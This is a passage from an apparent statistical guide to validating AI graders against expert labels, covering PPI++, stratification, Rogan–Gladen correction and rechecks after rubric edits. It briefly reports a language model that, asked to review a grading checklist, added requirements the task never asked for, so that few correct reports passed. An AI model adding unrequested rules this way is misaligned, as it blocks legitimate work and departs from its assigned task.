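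A small pool of unlabelled data limits how many labels even an excellent predictor can replace. In one of their applications, they planned a study of the mix of two types of pancreatic cell, which needed 785 labelled cells without predictions. A model based on 20 genes predicted the type with a squared correlation of 0.98. That should have removed the need for nearly all the labels, but with only 500 unlabelled cells the study still needed 306. In another application, on blood pressure, the pool of 2,000 people was ample but the models were weaker. With squared correlations of 0.22 to 0.26, they reduced the number of labels needed from 187 to between 142 and 149.

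**Comparing two models.** The same formulas apply to the difference between two pass rates. If experts label 100 responses from each of two models on separate prompts, and both models resemble the running example, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points with expert labels alone and 4.6 with PPI++. Each model gets its own correction, so the comparison isn't distorted if the grader makes more errors on one model than on the other. When both models answer the same prompts, the team should apply PPI++ to the difference between their verdicts on each prompt. The gain from PPI++ then depends on how well the grader predicts which model the expert will favour on a prompt, which it may do much better or worse than it predicts the separate verdicts.

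Chen, Guo and Li warn that their power formulas can be noticeably wrong with fewer than 20 expert labels, because the estimated standard error becomes unstable. In 1,000 simulated studies per setting, calculated power was close to actual power in most settings, but it was about 10% too high for accurate graders with 20 labels. As with the Wald interval, the confidence interval is far too short when a small sample contains no disagreements.

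Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a method for such small sets in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. It estimates the model's failure rate together with the grader's two error rates, and limits each error rate to a range based on the labelled cases. The range is the middle 75% of a beta posterior like the one used earlier for agreement rates. This prevents an odd sample from producing implausible error rates, but it introduces some bias. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't use strata. A version with strata based on the grader's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. For a published score, however, 100 labels with PPI++ are a better basis than 20 labels with any method.

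### Planning in two stages

Kim approaches the problem from the other direction. The team first works out how many expert labels it would need without a grader, n\*. It then has the grader judge N cases and sends a random subset of them to experts. Kim's estimator for this design comes from research on missing data. It stays valid even if the grader predicts the experts badly, because the team itself decides at random which cases lack an expert label. The number of labels that gives the same precision as n\* is

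n = n\*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² n\*/N)

Here N includes the cases that experts label. In Kim's example, the target n\* is 200 labels and the squared correlation ρ² is 0.70. If the grader judges 2,000 cases, 65 expert labels give the same precision as 200 without the grader. With 100 expert labels, 400 graded cases are enough. However many cases the grader judges, that precision requires at least n\*(1 − ρ²) expert labels, which is 60 in this example.

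A squared correlation of 0.70 is demanding, because it requires a correlation of 0.84. The grader in the running example would need 138 expert labels instead of 65 to reach the same target with the same 2,000 cases. Grading more cases saves few expert labels when the grader is poor. With a target of 100 and a squared correlation of 0.1, doubling the graded cases from 200 to 400 lowers the number of expert labels from 95 to 92. With a squared correlation of 0.8, the same doubling lowers it from 33 to 25.

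With this kind of planning, a validation study estimates how many expert labels the grader will save. Kim points out that even a grader with modest agreement can reduce the number of expert labels, and that improving a prompt is worth the effort only if the team knows how many labels the improvement will save. A team that insists on a minimum kappa either accepts the grader and stops collecting labels, or rejects it and doesn't use it at all.

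The main danger is overestimating the correlation, which leads the team to collect too few labels. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can cause this. In the running example, the interval for kappa runs from 0.38 to 0.78, so the true saving in labels could be as low as 14% or as high as 61%. If the team plans for a correlation of 0.58 and collects 138 labels, but the true correlation is 0.38, the result will be as precise as one from about 160 expert labels instead of 200. Collecting 174 labels would protect against this. Kim recommends such a conservative plan, or at least repeating the calculation for a range of plausible correlations.

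### More labels where the grader predicts badly

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of labels in this design too. Kim gives an example with two strata of 500 cases each, where the squared correlations are 0.8 and 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 expert labels takes 94 labels with the best split, 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second. Labelling the same share of both strata would take about 101.

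This saving of 7% is typical. Kim's largest was 12.9%, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.1. With 0.6 and 0.3, it was just over 2%. The saving is greatest when the grader predicts well on most cases, because an even split then puts many labels where they add little. A bad split wastes many more labels than a good one saves. In the same example, 195 labels, with 150 in the first stratum and 45 in the second, would give no more precision than 94 labels split in the best way.

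Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, calculate a PPI++ estimate with a separate weight for each stratum, then average the estimates by the strata's shares of all cases. This helps if the grader is too strict on one kind of case and too lenient on another, since a single correction would treat the two alike. They prove that, in large samples, stratifying never increases the variance of an average if the team labels each stratum in proportion to its size. The variance stays the same only if the experts' pass rate doesn't differ between strata and neither does the grader's.

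Stratified PPI was tested with ten strata based on the grader's score, and the grader's confidence was used to decide how many labels each stratum should get. On a set of 2,727 summaries in several languages, 300 human ratings combined with the grader's scores gave about the same precision as 600 human ratings would have given alone. On a set of answers with cited evidence, the confidence interval was up to about 20% narrower with PPI++ than with human ratings alone, and up to about 30% narrower with stratified PPI.

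Most of the gain may come from stratifying the sample rather than from the correction. Liu and colleagues compared a fitted correction with a stratum-weighted average of the human labels alone, using the same samples. In eight tests on human preferences, correcting an unstratified sample lowered the squared error by 5% to 38%. With ten strata and a separate correction weight in each, the correction raised the error by 3% to 9%, because each stratum had too few labels to estimate its weight reliably. Even with the best possible weights for the ten strata, which a team could know only by labelling everything, the correction lowered the error by just 1.00% to 5.27%.

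The two results are compatible. Fisch and colleagues compared stratified PPI with unstratified methods, while Liu and colleagues started from an already stratified sample. Stratification and correction both use the grader's score to compensate for an unlucky sample, so adding one to the other gains little.

When verdicts are either met or not met and the pool is very large, weighting the 92% and the 36% by how often the grader gives each verdict in the pool produces exactly the PPI++ estimate: 0.74 × 0.923 + 0.26 × 0.364 = 77.8%. A team that hasn't yet chosen its cases can therefore sample in proportion to the grader's verdicts and take the weighted average, without fitting anything. If it already has random labels, PPI++ gives practically the same precision. Moving some labels to the less predictable verdict adds little precision. In the running example, putting 34 of the 100 labels on "not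 met" verdicts instead of 22 would reduce the standard error from 3.3 to 3.1 points.

If the grader gives finer scores, a few strata are better than many. On one set with four groups of tasks and a budget of 100 labels, Liu and colleagues found that five strata per group gave a smaller error than ten, which left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each.

### Estimating agreement the same way

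PPI++ can also estimate the agreement rate. The outcome is then 1 if the grader and expert agree on a case and 0 if they don't. This is known only for the labelled cases, so the team needs a predictor of agreement that is available for every case. A second grader's verdicts can provide one, because the first grader is more likely to match the expert when the second grader agrees with it.

Suppose a second grader judges the 100 cases in the running example. It agrees with the first grader on 80 of the 86 cases where the first matched the experts and, because graders often share errors, on 7 of the 14 where the first did not. The correlation between the first grader's agreement with the experts and its agreement with the second grader is 0.44. If both graders also judge a very large pool of cases without expert labels, this correlation reduces the number of expert labels needed by about 20%.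 With the original 100 labels, the standard error of the 86% agreement rate falls from 3.5 to 3.1 percentage points. Testing whether agreement exceeds 80% would take about 200 expert labels instead of about 250.

The two graders agree with each other on 87% of the labelled cases. If they agree on only 83% of the pool, the pool is probably harder, and the estimate falls from 86% to 84%. The drop is the 4-point difference multiplied by the weight, which is 0.46 here. The calculation never substitutes agreement between graders for agreement with the expert. In the astronomy study described earlier, two graders agreed with each other much more than with the professional team. The labelled cases would have revealed this difference, and PPI++ would have corrected for it.

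Some predictors require no extra work. Using the first grader's verdict saves about 12% of the labels in the running example, the same as stratifying by verdict. The grader's confidence is another option, but it is less dependable. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) examined whether human annotators agree more often on items where a language model puts most of its probability on one label. In one dataset, this held for two of the three models, while the third showed a weaker and uneven pattern. In the second dataset, agreement was highest where the models were most certain but followed no consistent pattern at intermediate levels of certainty. Even a correlation of 0.3 between confidence and agreement would save only 9% of the labels.

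Kappa and Youden's J aren't simple averages, so the formulas above don't apply to them directly. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) describes an alternative that resamples both the labelled cases and the pool. For kappa, the second grader would stand in for the expert. In each resample, the team calculates the first grader's kappa with the expert on the labelled cases, then adds a weighted correction: the first grader's kappa with the second grader on the pool, minus the same figure on the labelled cases. An initial round of resampling sets the weight, which should be close to 0 if the second grader's verdicts don't help predict the expert's.

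## When combining labels saves little or misleads

In the running example, PPI++ saves about a third of the expert labels. Developers would most like such savings on their newest models, whose work takes experts longest to judge, but a grader tends to save the fewest labels on those models.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit for graders that are no more accurate than the model they evaluate. In their setting, experts give met-or-not-met verdicts on a random sample, and the grader judges this sample and any number of other cases. Suppose the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the experts pass the model's responses. Then no unbiased correction of the grader's verdicts can estimate the model's pass rate more precisely than twice as many expert labels would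 on their own.

The condition makes most sense for true-or-false questions. If the grader answers each question itself and passes the responses that match its answer, its agreement rate is its own accuracy, and the pass rate is the model's accuracy. For other tasks, a useful comparison is a grader that marks everything as met, which agrees with the experts exactly as often as they pass the model. A grader under the limit agrees with them no more often than that.

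A simplified version of the proof takes four steps. Let b be the experts' pass rate, and suppose the pool is very large.

1. With PPI++, the expert labels only have to account for the variation among the responses the grader passes, and among those it fails.
2. If the rarer expert verdict makes up a share u of one of these groups, the variance within the group is u(1 − u). This is at least u/2, because u is at most one half.
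3. Averaged over the two groups, u is the error rate of someone who guesses the expert's verdict as well as possible from the grader's. Under the condition, no way of guessing beats "always met", which is wrong on a share 1 − b of the responses. The remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2.
4. The total variance is b(1 − b), so the remaining share is at least 1/(2b), which is never less than half.

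The labels are therefore equivalent to at most 2b times their number, where b is the model's pass rate. This factor is close to two only for a model that passes nearly everything. At a pass rate of 80%, 100 labels are equivalent to at most 160. Reaching 160 requires a grader that, in every 100 responses, fails all 20 bad ones and also 20 of the 80 good ones.

### When a rubric lifts the limit

The condition does not apply to the grader in the running example, because it agrees with the expert on 86% of judgements and the expert passes only 80%. Dorner and colleagues also prove a looser limit for this case. If the grader makes ε times as many errors as the model, with ε below 1, the labels are worth at most 2/ε times their number. Here ε is 14/20 = 0.7, so the limit is about 2.9. The actual factor is 1.5, so the saving can be small even when the condition does not apply.

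Dorner and colleagues name two exceptions: tasks that are much easier to judge than to do, and tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised grader. A reference answer or a detailed rubric can make a task much easier to judge, because an expert has already worked out what a good response contains. A grader that couldn't solve a physics problem can still compare the final number with the correct one. But a rubric doesn't help much if checking a criterion, such as "the proof contains no errors", takes the same skill as doing the task. This may be why the clinical grader that Zhao and colleagues tested did much better on calculations than on the use of medical evidence.

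A grader can also lose its advantage as models improve. The next table keeps sensitivity at 0.90 and specificity at 0.70, as in the running example, and changes only the model's quality.

| Experts pass | Grader agrees with experts | Factor-of-two limit applies | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | No | 38% |
| 80% | 86% | No | 34% |
| 90% | 88% | Yes | 24% |
| 95% | 89% | Yes | 15% |

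Agreement rises from row to row while the saving falls by more than half. Dorner and colleagues prove that an agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100% does not guarantee any saving, even if the grader's average score is exactly right. For example, if experts pass 95% of responses and a grader passes 95% at random, the two agree 90.5% of the time, but the grader saves no labels.

Youden's J is more informative because it bounds the share of labels saved with a very large pool, which is at least 4b(1 − b)J² and at most J. For the running example, that range is 23% to 60%. In the paper's measurements, the savings were usually much closer to the lower bound.

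### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Without an answer key, the graders compared each response with their own answer. The labels were worth less than twice their number except when leading models of 2024 graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot responses, the factor was below two for every model, though close to it for some. These models are old, but the proof also applies to new ones.

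Using the grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings, but the savings factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Splitting the test into its 57 subjects made little difference. Even with a stronger model grading GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only 6 subjects for one grader and 1 for another.

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, measured the gain for systems that look up passages before they answer a question. They wanted to know how often one such system behaved as it should, by answering correctly when it had found the right passages and declining when it hadn't. With 200 human-labelled questions, the 95% interval had a full width of 0.094. Another 500 questions with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini reduced this to 0.084, and 5,000 reduced it to 0.080. The average error of the estimate hardly changed, at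 1.74 percentage points without the extra verdicts and 1.70 with 5,000 of them.

The 5,000 verdicts narrowed the interval about as much as 75 more human labels would have. For the simpler question of how often the system answered correctly, they were equivalent to about 35 more labels. The verdicts didn't help more because the grader was too lenient. It accepted 88% of the correct answers but also 43% of the wrong ones, a J of 0.45.

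When a team compares two systems, the saving from automatic scores is the squared correlation between the difference in the systems' human scores on a text and the difference in their automatic scores on that text. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studied such comparisons on six datasets from a yearly machine translation competition. With 80 human-scored texts and 800 others, adding automatic scores consistently raised the power of the comparison, but the power curves stayed close together. MetricX, a model trained to score translations, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU, which counts matching word sequences.

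In the same data, teams could save more by having people score both systems on the same texts. Compared with using different texts for each system, this reduced the number of human scores needed by 56% to 64% on three datasets and by 14% to 36% on the other three, without any automatic scores. A team comparing two models should therefore have people score both on the same cases before it considers adding an AI grader.

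### Very small labelled sets

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe PPI++ as essentially never worse than expert labels alone or plain PPI. This is true for large samples, where the weight on the grader is almost exactly right. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses smaller samples, where the weight is uncertain.

With few expert labels, error in estimating the weight can outweigh the benefit of using the grader. If scores are normally distributed and the pool is very large, estimating the weight multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3). PPI++ then has lower variance than the n expert labels alone only if the correlation between grader and expert is stronger than 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.35 for 10 labels, 0.24 for 20 and 0.10 for 100. The running example's correlation of 0.58 is well above all three, so estimating the weight is rarely the problem for a decent grader.

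The interval is a bigger problem. The usual formula treats the weight as known in advance, but the team chose it to fit these labels as well as possible, so the leftover variation looks smaller than it is. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons between two equally good systems, using data with occasional extreme values. With few labels, the standard test found a difference more than the intended 5% of the time. They attribute this to the normal approximation and to unstable estimates of the variances and the weight.

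Met-or-not-met verdicts can fail worse. With the running example's 14% disagreement rate, a sample of 10 labels contains no disagreements 22% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 5% of the time. When a sample contains no disagreements, the estimated weight is close to 1, so PPI++ returns the grader's raw pass rate with an error bar of almost zero width.

For comparisons between two systems, Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test. It randomly swaps the two systems' labels on each text, keeping the human and automatic scores together, and checks how often the swapped data show a difference as large as the real one. The test has slightly less power and assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average. A team that wants a single pass rate from fewer than about 30 labels can report a Wilson interval from the expert labels alone. This loses little precision, because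 even a perfectly chosen weight would only reduce the standard error at 20 labels from 8.9 to 7.3 points.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For a grader, it is

corrected pass rate = (grader's pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

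In the running example, this gives (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 80%. The formula reverses the earlier one, in which this grader's reported pass rate is 0.6 times the true pass rate plus 0.3.

Dividing by J also magnifies every sampling error. If the labelled set contains m₁ responses that the expert passed and m₀ that the expert failed, N is the size of the pool, g the grader's pass rate and p the corrected rate, the variance is approximately

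[ g(1 − g)/N + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

Halving J multiplies the variance by roughly four or more. With a very large pool, the running example's 100 labels give a standard error of 5.6 points. The expert labels alone would be more precise, at 4.0 points, and PPI++ would be more precise still, at 3.3.

In general, when the labels are a random sample and the pool is very large, the Rogan–Gladen variance equals the PPI++ variance divided by ρ², the squared correlation between grader and expert. The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore improves on the expert labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. The factor-of-two result implies that a grader no more accurate than the model can never meet this condition. Lee and colleagues derive a similar condition for graders that are equally accurate on good and bad responses. Such a grader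 must be right more than 85% of the time if experts pass half the responses, and about 89% of the time if they pass 80%.

Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels give an interval with a full width of 0.1 when sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7. This figure assumes an unusual case, in which the grader passes 30% of responses, which corrects to a true pass rate of zero. Their interval can't extend below zero, so it loses its lower half. The next table uses their variance formula to calculate the labels needed for the same width at more typical pass rates. For Rogan–Gladen, half of the labels are on responses that experts failed.

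| Grader passes | True pass rate | Rogan–Gladen | Expert labels alone | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 883 | 342 | 233 |
| 70% | 67% | 541 | 342 | 212 |
| 78% | 80% | 564 | 246 | 164 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues, who proved that PPI is more efficient, also compared the methods on real votes between pairs of chatbots. They treated a random 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair, as labelled and used two graders with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate had an average full width of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is wide enough to cover most possible win rates. But PPI++ didn't save any labels either, because the labelled votes alone would have given a width of about 0.24 to 0.26.

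### Using one model's labels for another

The main argument for Rogan–Gladen is that it may let a team reuse its labels. PPI and PPI++ need expert labels on a random sample of each new model's responses, but Rogan–Gladen needs only the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which the team might already know from labeling an older model's responses.

Suppose the team in the running example wants to evaluate a weaker model that truly passes 50% of the time. If the grader's error rates stay the same, it will pass 60% of this model's responses. With the old labels, Rogan–Gladen gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 50%, which is correct. Plain PPI gives 62%, and PPI++ gives 70%.

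PPI++ does worst because it treats most of the drop in the grader's pass rate as the result of an unlucky sample. This is reasonable when the labelled cases and the pool come from the same population, but here the new model really is worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ can use another model's labels correctly only if its weight is 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen. Any method that shares labels this way has to divide by J.

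Lee and colleagues confirmed the advantage in simulations that fixed the true pass rate of the new responses at 50% and varied that of the labelled ones from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, while PPI and the other corrections were biased whenever the two rates differed. The simulations kept the grader's error rates the same in both sets. Those rates stay the same if the sets differ only in their mix of good and bad responses, but probably not if one set has more borderline responses.

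Even when the assumption holds, old labels give much less precision than the same number of new ones. For the weaker model, the 100 old labels give a standard error of 9.0 points. About 31 new expert labels would give the same standard error without the grader, or about 20 with PPI++. At 12 minutes per label, 31 labels take about six hours.

**A comparison with the wrong sign.** Fiedler tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader read a model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key replaced expert labels. On biology, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's responses but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses and 75% of Gemma's.

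Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw verdicts because the grader was harsher on Gemma's correct responses. Rogan–Gladen with labels from Qwen alone divided this gap by 0.38, the grader's J on Qwen's responses, and put Gemma 33.0 points behind. This more than doubled the error, yet the result looked conclusive because the 95% interval, 19.4 to 49.3 points, excluded zero. A second grader also wrongly ranked Qwen above Gemma.

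Separate labels for each model removed the false certainty from Rogan–Gladen, but the interval became too wide to be useful, running from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points did not include the true gap. Fiedler takes this as a sign that no method works well with a grader this poor. An unlucky split of the questions may be part of the reason, because the study used only one split and PPI++ relies mainly on the labels when J is this low.

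Lee and colleagues' result holds if a grader makes errors at the same rates on both models. Fiedler shows two graders that didn't, so the two results are compatible. Fiedler's graders had no reference answer and were often weak, so the error rates of a good grader with a detailed rubric may differ less between models. But a team can't assume this, because in Li's study of coding agents, graders accepted more failing patches as the agents became more capable.

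**What it takes to check.** Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with an interval for the difference. On biology, answer-key labels for both models on 239 of the 717 questions were enough to detect a gap of 0.29, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.46. Smaller gaps need far more labels. The next table shows how many labels a team needs on each model for 80% power, given the running example's error rates. The last two columns give the error in the corrected pass rate if the team misses the gap and the new model's true pass rate is 80%.

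| Gap in J | Labels per model | Error if sensitivity differs | Error if specificity differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 200 | 40 points | 10 points |
| 0.20 | 460 | 27 points | 7 points |
| 0.10 | 1,830 | 13 points | 3 points |

A team should also compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in J. On engineering questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 on Gemma's responses and 0.80 on Qwen's. The shared correction put Gemma 20.8 points ahead when the true lead was 1.2. If most responses are good, checking sensitivity takes fewer labels than checking J. About 245 labels per model are enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80. Detecting a fall to 0.85 takes about 850, and a fall of that size would shift the corrected rate by almost 7 points.

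An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the error rates are equal either. On mathematics questions, the two values of J were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference just included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

PPI++ needs no such check, because it uses labels on outputs from the model under evaluation, and the team can choose those outputs at random. In the running example, 164 new labels are enough to estimate a model's pass rate to within 5 points, but a team would need more than that just to find out whether the grader's sensitivity had fallen by 10 points. For one or two new models, it is therefore better to use new labels for PPI++ than to justify reusing old ones.

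Sharing labels makes more sense for a rough ranking of many models, if error rates were stable in earlier checks on several similar models. The team should still collect new labels for any model that is unusually strong or writes in a different style, and for any pair of models with close scores.

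## Checking a grader again after its rubric changes

Teams rewrite their rubrics when a criterion proves ambiguous, a new kind of failure appears or users complain about the grades. Even a well-meant edit can change the standard substantially. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a language model review a hand-written checklist four times for gaps and ambiguity. The checklist was used to grade security reports, and a report had to meet every item to pass. Before the reviews, 97% of the correct reports passed. Afterwards, 6% passed in one run and 11% in another, mostly because the model had added requirements for advice on fixing the problems, which the task did not ask for.

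Checking that several graders still agree with each other does not show whether they still agree with experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model clarify the parts of a rubric for news summaries on which five graders disagreed most. The graders then agreed more with each other, by 0.07 on a scale similar to kappa's, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. After editing a rubric, a team therefore needs to check the grader against expert labels again, though it can reuse some of the old ones.

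### Which old labels still apply

A label is an expert's answer to one question about one response, so it stays valid as long as the question keeps its meaning, even if the grader changes. If the team in the running example only switches to a newer model or adds examples to the grader's prompt, all 100 labels still apply, and the team only has to rerun the grader. If the question itself changes, which labels the team can keep depends on the edit.

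| Edit to the criterion | Old "met" labels | Old "not met" labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keep | Keep |
| Strictly harder to meet | Label again | Keep |
| Strictly easier to meet | Keep | Label again |
| Split into two parts | Keep for both parts | Label again for each part |
| Reworded in any other way | Label again | Label again |

Suppose the criterion asked whether a response mentions a side effect, and the team now requires at least two. A response that mentioned none still fails, so the 20 "not met" labels stand. The expert has to recheck the other 80 responses, which takes 16 hours at 12 minutes each.

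Making a criterion clearer changes how people answer. The coders in Nakamura and colleagues' study agreed far more once the rules were clearer, so they must have classified many texts differently. Relabelling a small sample is weak evidence that the old labels still hold. Even if 30 new labels all match the old ones, up to 10% of the old labels could be out of date. A team should store the exact wording of the criterion with each label, or it won't be able to tell later which wording each label was based on.

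Expert labels can become outdated even if nobody edits the rubric. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when an unchanged grader loses agreement because the cases it receives change. Labels on last year's responses are still correct, but they no longer show how well the grader does on this year's responses.

**Unchanged criteria.** Expert labels on an unchanged criterion are still valid, but the grader's old verdicts on it may not be. If the grader receives one criterion at a time, edits to other criteria can't affect its verdict on this one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* graded this way for its main results to avoid halo effects, where the impression from one criterion influences the verdict on another. Other graders read the whole rubric at once. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed only the order of the four or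 six criteria in such a prompt, which significantly shifted the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared giving a grader yes-or-no checks of instruction following separately and all together. GPT-4o's rank correlation with experts was 0.464 when it received the checks separately and 0.167 when it received them together, and in the second case it answered "yes" too often. The effect can be much smaller with newer models and simple checks. When Asgari and colleagues placed the same check in a longer or shorter checklist, 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers changed, hardly more than the 0% to 3.2% when they reran an identical checklist. Since grader verdicts cost little, the safest course is to run the new version of the grader on every judgement that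 still has a valid label.

### Comparing both versions on the same judgements

When the old and new versions of the grader judge the same labelled set, only the verdicts that changed help show which version is better. If a criterion can only be met or not met, each changed verdict is either an improvement, where only the new version agrees with the expert, or a regression, where only the old version does.

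McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether improvements and regressions split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If there are b improvements and c regressions, the change in agreement is (b − c)/n, and the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If few verdicts changed, the team should use exact binomial probabilities instead. If the new version of the running example's grader gained 10 agreements and lost 12, the exact p-value is 0.83 and the interval for the change runs from 11 points worse to 7 points better, so the 100 labels provide almost no evidence about which version is better.

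No result can be significant with fewer than six changed verdicts, and with six to eight, all must change in the same direction. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared AI and human listeners on at most eight clips at a time. Only 2 of its 48 comparisons passed the exact test, both with splits of eight to none. Larger one-sided splits are convincing. After one of the rubric reviews that Asgari and colleagues studied, 12 of 36 correct reports went from passing to failing, and none went the other way (p = 0.0005).

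To plan a comparison, let d be the share of verdicts that change and Δ the change in agreement. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the team needs

n = [1.96 √d + 0.842 √(d − Δ²)]² / Δ²

If 6% of judgements improve and 3% worsen, d is 0.09 and Δ is 0.03, so the team needs about 780 labelled judgements. With a separate sample for each version, detecting a rise from 86% to 89% takes about 1,900 labels per version, or 3,800 in total. Pairing therefore needs fewer labels by a factor of 2.4, even compared with just one of the two separate samples. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found similar savings across 40 pairs of language models on benchmark questions, with a median factor of 2.15 and a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The factor is larger when the two sets of results are more closely correlated, so pairing tends to save more after small edits.

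Often the team only wants to know that an edit didn't make the grader worse. If the two versions are equally good and 9% of verdicts change, showing that the new one is at most 3 points worse takes about 620 labels with a one-sided 5% test. A non-significant McNemar result doesn't show this. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested ways of reducing graders' biases on 400 shared items, asks readers to treat such results as "no evidence of effect at n=400". With 45 changed verdicts among 400 items, a test has 80% power only for differences of about 4.7 points or more.

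### Labelling only the verdicts that changed

Finding out where two versions differ takes no expert labels. If the criterion means the same for both versions, so that one expert verdict can serve as the reference for both, the team can save most of the work:

1. Run both versions on a large random pool of current cases, and calculate the share d of judgements on which their verdicts differ.
2. Draw a random sample of the differing judgements and send them to experts, without showing which version gave which verdict.
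3. If the new version is right on a share q of the sample, the estimated change in agreement is d(2q − 1).

Suppose the old and new versions of the grader differ on 450 of 5,000 judgements, or 9%. Experts label 70 of the 450 and agree with the new version on 47. The estimated gain in agreement with experts is 0.09 × (2 × 0.671 − 1), or 3.1 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 5. Labelling these 70 takes 14 hours of expert time, compared with 156 hours for 780 randomly chosen judgements.

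| Verdicts that change | Detect a 3-point gain: random judgements | Detect a 3-point gain: changed verdicts only | Rule out a 3-point loss: random judgements | Rule out a 3-point loss: changed verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 22 | 340 | 17 |
| 9% | 780 | 70 | 620 | 56 |
| 15% | 1,310 | 196 | 1,030 | 155 |

The formulas are rough for the smallest samples, where the exact test can require a few more labels. For very small edits, the team may need no labels, because if only 2% of verdicts change, agreement can't have fallen by more than 2 percentage points.

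Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, used this idea in a system that tests each new version of a model before release. If two versions differ on 10% of predictions, the system needs 2,188 labels, a tenth of the test set, to measure the change to within one point with 99.99% confidence. Labeling would take about 3 hours at the 5 seconds per label they assumed, but 438 hours at 12 minutes per label. Few teams that need expert labels can meet that standard of precision and confidence.

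The large pool can also cover systems that are missing from the labelled set. Asgari and colleagues also tried accepting a rubric edit only if it caused little damage on 36 labelled reports from four cloud systems. They accepted one edit because it changed no verdict on those reports, but on eight other systems it cut the share of correct reports that the grader passed from 96% to 71%. Running the grader with both versions of the rubric on unlabelled reports from all the systems would have revealed the changed verdicts.

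Having experts label only the changed verdicts lets the team estimate the change in agreement, not its level. Experts never see the mistakes that both versions make, so a 3-point gain looks the same whether agreement rose from 86% to 89% or from 60% to 63%. The team can add the gain to an earlier agreement rate if the labels behind that rate are still valid and the cases are of the same kind. In the running example this gives 89%, still with a half-width of about 7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the first 100 labels.

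Agreement can also rise while the grader gets worse at catching bad work. Suppose the edit makes the grader more lenient, and the nine verdicts that change per 100 judgements all go from "not met" to "met". Six of the changes pass good responses that the old version wrongly failed, and three pass bad responses that it had correctly failed. Agreement rises from 86% to 89% and sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.975, but specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.55 and Youden's J from 0.60 to 0.53. The team should therefore count changes in each direction separately.

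Some verdicts change whenever a grader runs again, even if its rubric stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run with nothing changed. The outcome differed on 21.2% of prompts, although the overall score moved by only about one point. A team should therefore run the old version twice and count how many verdicts change before attributing changes to an edit. Random changes don't favour either version, so McNemar's test remains valid, but they increase the number of changed verdicts and therefore the number of labels needed. Taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces these random changes, provided the team will also use the grader that way.

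### Tuning a grader on its own test

Every comparison so far assumes that nobody used the expert labels to write the new version. In practice, teams read the disagreements, adjust the prompt and measure agreement on the same labels again. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts that all have a true agreement rate of 86%, and any two of them differ on about 10% of verdicts. With 100 labels, the highest-scoring prompt will reach about 90% on average by chance. With 400 labels, it would reach about 88%.

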